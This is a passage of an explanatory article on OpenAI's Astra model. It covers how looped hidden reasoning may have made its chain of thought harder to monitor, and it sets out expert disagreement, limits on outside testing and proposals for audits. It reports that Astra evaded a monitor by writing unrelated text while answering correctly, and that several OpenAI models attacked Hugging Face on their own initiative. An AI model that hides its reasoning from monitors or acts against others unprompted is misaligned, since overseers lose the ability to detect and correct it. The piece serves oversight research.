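Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts, so the difference between 70% and 62% could be chance. The overall decline is consistent with Astra working through the chain and sometimes failing partway. Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. He roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps, some involving fairly rare facts, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed two or three. He thinks people who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, so the half-hour horizon in maths doesn't apply to these questions.

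The questions Subramani gave Astra closely resemble the riddle about the country shaped like a boot. Wang and Reid could look inside Ouro for "Italy" between the question and the answer, and test whether the model used it. Subramani had no access to Astra's internals and could only count correct answers.

### Architecture or capability

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called the reported architecture possibly the worst single development for AI safety so far. He mainly feared that OpenAI would extend the hidden reasoning until the written reasoning became useless for oversight. He had helped investigate a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative, and the investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. Nanda was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he also feared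 a gradual move towards many more loops. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, considers the alarm exaggerated because looping only means reusing layers, as Nanbeige does with its 22.

These positions are closer than they sound. Greenblatt and Nanda both worry mainly about later models, and Kahn heard the same concern from several other experts. The sharper disagreement is about why Astra itself is harder to monitor.

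Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper and now at OpenAI, attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence and rules out the architecture and direct training pressure on the chain of thought. He points out that Astra's control over the text rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and that across several generations this control correlates strongly with ability without written reasoning. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the rise in control. That statement doesn't cover the rise in ability without written reasoning, where a loop would most plausibly matter.

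The two increases may also be connected. If control rose during reinforcement learning while the architecture stayed the same, the training was probably the immediate cause. But a model can answer correctly while filling its chain of thought with text about sunlight and mugs only if it can find the answer without that text. Looping could add this hidden ability, which training then teaches the model to use. Korbak's correlation is compatible with both this explanation and his own.

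The size of the jump is the main argument against explaining it by general capability gains alone. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that general progress would have brought the horizon to between 5 and 9 minutes, well short of 30, and suggests that something else probably changed. Subramani offers a possible explanation of how looping could have a large effect even at modest total depth. In an ordinary model, the layers that retrieve a fact may come too early to help with the second step of a chain of reasoning, whereas a looped model can use them again. Each iteration also passes on a whole hidden state, which can hold far more information than a single written token.

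Results from Inkling 2 Mini give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Doubling its effective depth multiplied its horizon by 2.3, while Astra's horizon in maths is 8.6 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If looping doubled Astra's depth and had a similar effect, other causes would have to account for the remaining factor of 3.7. The comparison is crude, because the models differ enormously in size, the tests used different tasks, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much deeper Astra is than its predecessor. It still suggests that looping could be part of the explanation, but not all of it.

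OpenAI's study from November 2026 supports the same conclusion. It links unwritten reasoning to better text prediction, as Korbak does, but also to some architectural changes, so it doesn't rule out the loop as a cause. Separating the two causes in Astra would require figures on how well it predicts text, which only OpenAI has.

OpenAI added a sister model, GPT-6 Sol, to the system card on 22 September. It followed instructions about its chain of thought 23.2% of the time at the same length, much closer to GPT-5.6 Sol than to Astra. It also showed no tendency to evade the monitor when OpenAI merely mentioned the monitor. So the change is not shared by the whole GPT-6 family. If GPT-6 Sol uses the same amount of looping as Astra, looping alone can't be the cause. If it doesn't, its results fit both explanations, because it is also less capable.

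Greater capability probably accounts for much of the decline, and the contribution of looping is unknown. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that capability, OpenAI's explanation, is the more worrying one. A developer can stop using an architecture, but if capability is the cause, each stronger model will be harder to monitor. Pachocki says OpenAI cares deeply about readable reasoning and is working to strengthen it. But *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*, a summary of one of his essays, lists the diminishing effectiveness of chain-of-thought monitoring among his main points.

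### What outsiders cannot check

Even the official testers had limited access. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent. On long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it expected were missing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra, two of them with visible reasoning. It compared some results with those of GPT-5.5 because it could not access GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

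The public can't switch off Astra's written reasoning. Subramani and the time-horizon testers told the model to answer immediately, then relied on the report from OpenAI's software that it had used no reasoning tokens. Subramani considers the report credible because Astra still failed the harder questions, which it could presumably have solved with written steps.

The table sets out what outsiders can learn about Astra's loop and what would settle each question.

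| Question | Evidence available from outside | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How many iterations run, and who sets the number? | Response times, which also depend on batching and traffic | Layer counts, iteration counts and the stopping rule |
| Did looping reduce monitorability? | Comparisons with models that differ in many other ways | The same tests at several depths, or on a version trained without looping |
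| Do hidden states contain steps that the text omits? | Correct answers without written reasoning | Access to the states, to decode and edit them |
| Does a probe detect misbehaviour or only the prompt? | None | Access to the states, and an input-only baseline |
| Do users get the depth that OpenAI tested? | None | The settings used in testing and in service |

OpenAI could publish the iteration counts, the stopping rule and the settings without releasing any weights. It could also report how Astra's monitorability scores change with depth, as Thinking Machines did for its model's time horizon. Comparing Astra with a version trained without looping would give the best evidence on the cause, but training a second model of that size would be very expensive. A smaller pair of models trained with the same recipe would be a reasonable substitute.

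Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objects that publishing technical details of frontier models helps competitors catch up, which he thinks only an extraordinary public interest would justify. Giving auditors confidential access would largely avoid this problem. Dean Ball wants legislation that lets independent experts examine such architectural decisions and report to the government and the public. Pachocki's essay also proposes mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

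An auditor with access to the hidden states could repeat Subramani's questions with a Jacobian lens fitted to each iteration, looking for the city and then the inventor. The auditor could also edit the representation of the city to test whether Astra uses it. If Astra sets its own iteration count, the auditor could check whether it runs more iterations on questions with longer chains. These experiments would show whether the methods that partly worked on Ouro still work on a model with much more hidden reasoning.

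OpenAI is investigating monitors that read internal states as an alternative to reading the chain of thought. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicts that such monitors will match or beat chain-of-thought monitors within a year. Greenblatt doubts this, and adds that they could also do better only because the chain of thought had become nearly useless. Results from smaller looped models support Greenblatt's doubt, since even the best lens missed content that the model was not yet using.

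In the system card, OpenAI commits not to accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit, unless it finds new ways to demonstrate that a model's alignment holds up in unfamiliar situations. It gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders could repeat every public test on the next model and still not know whether OpenAI had kept the commitment.
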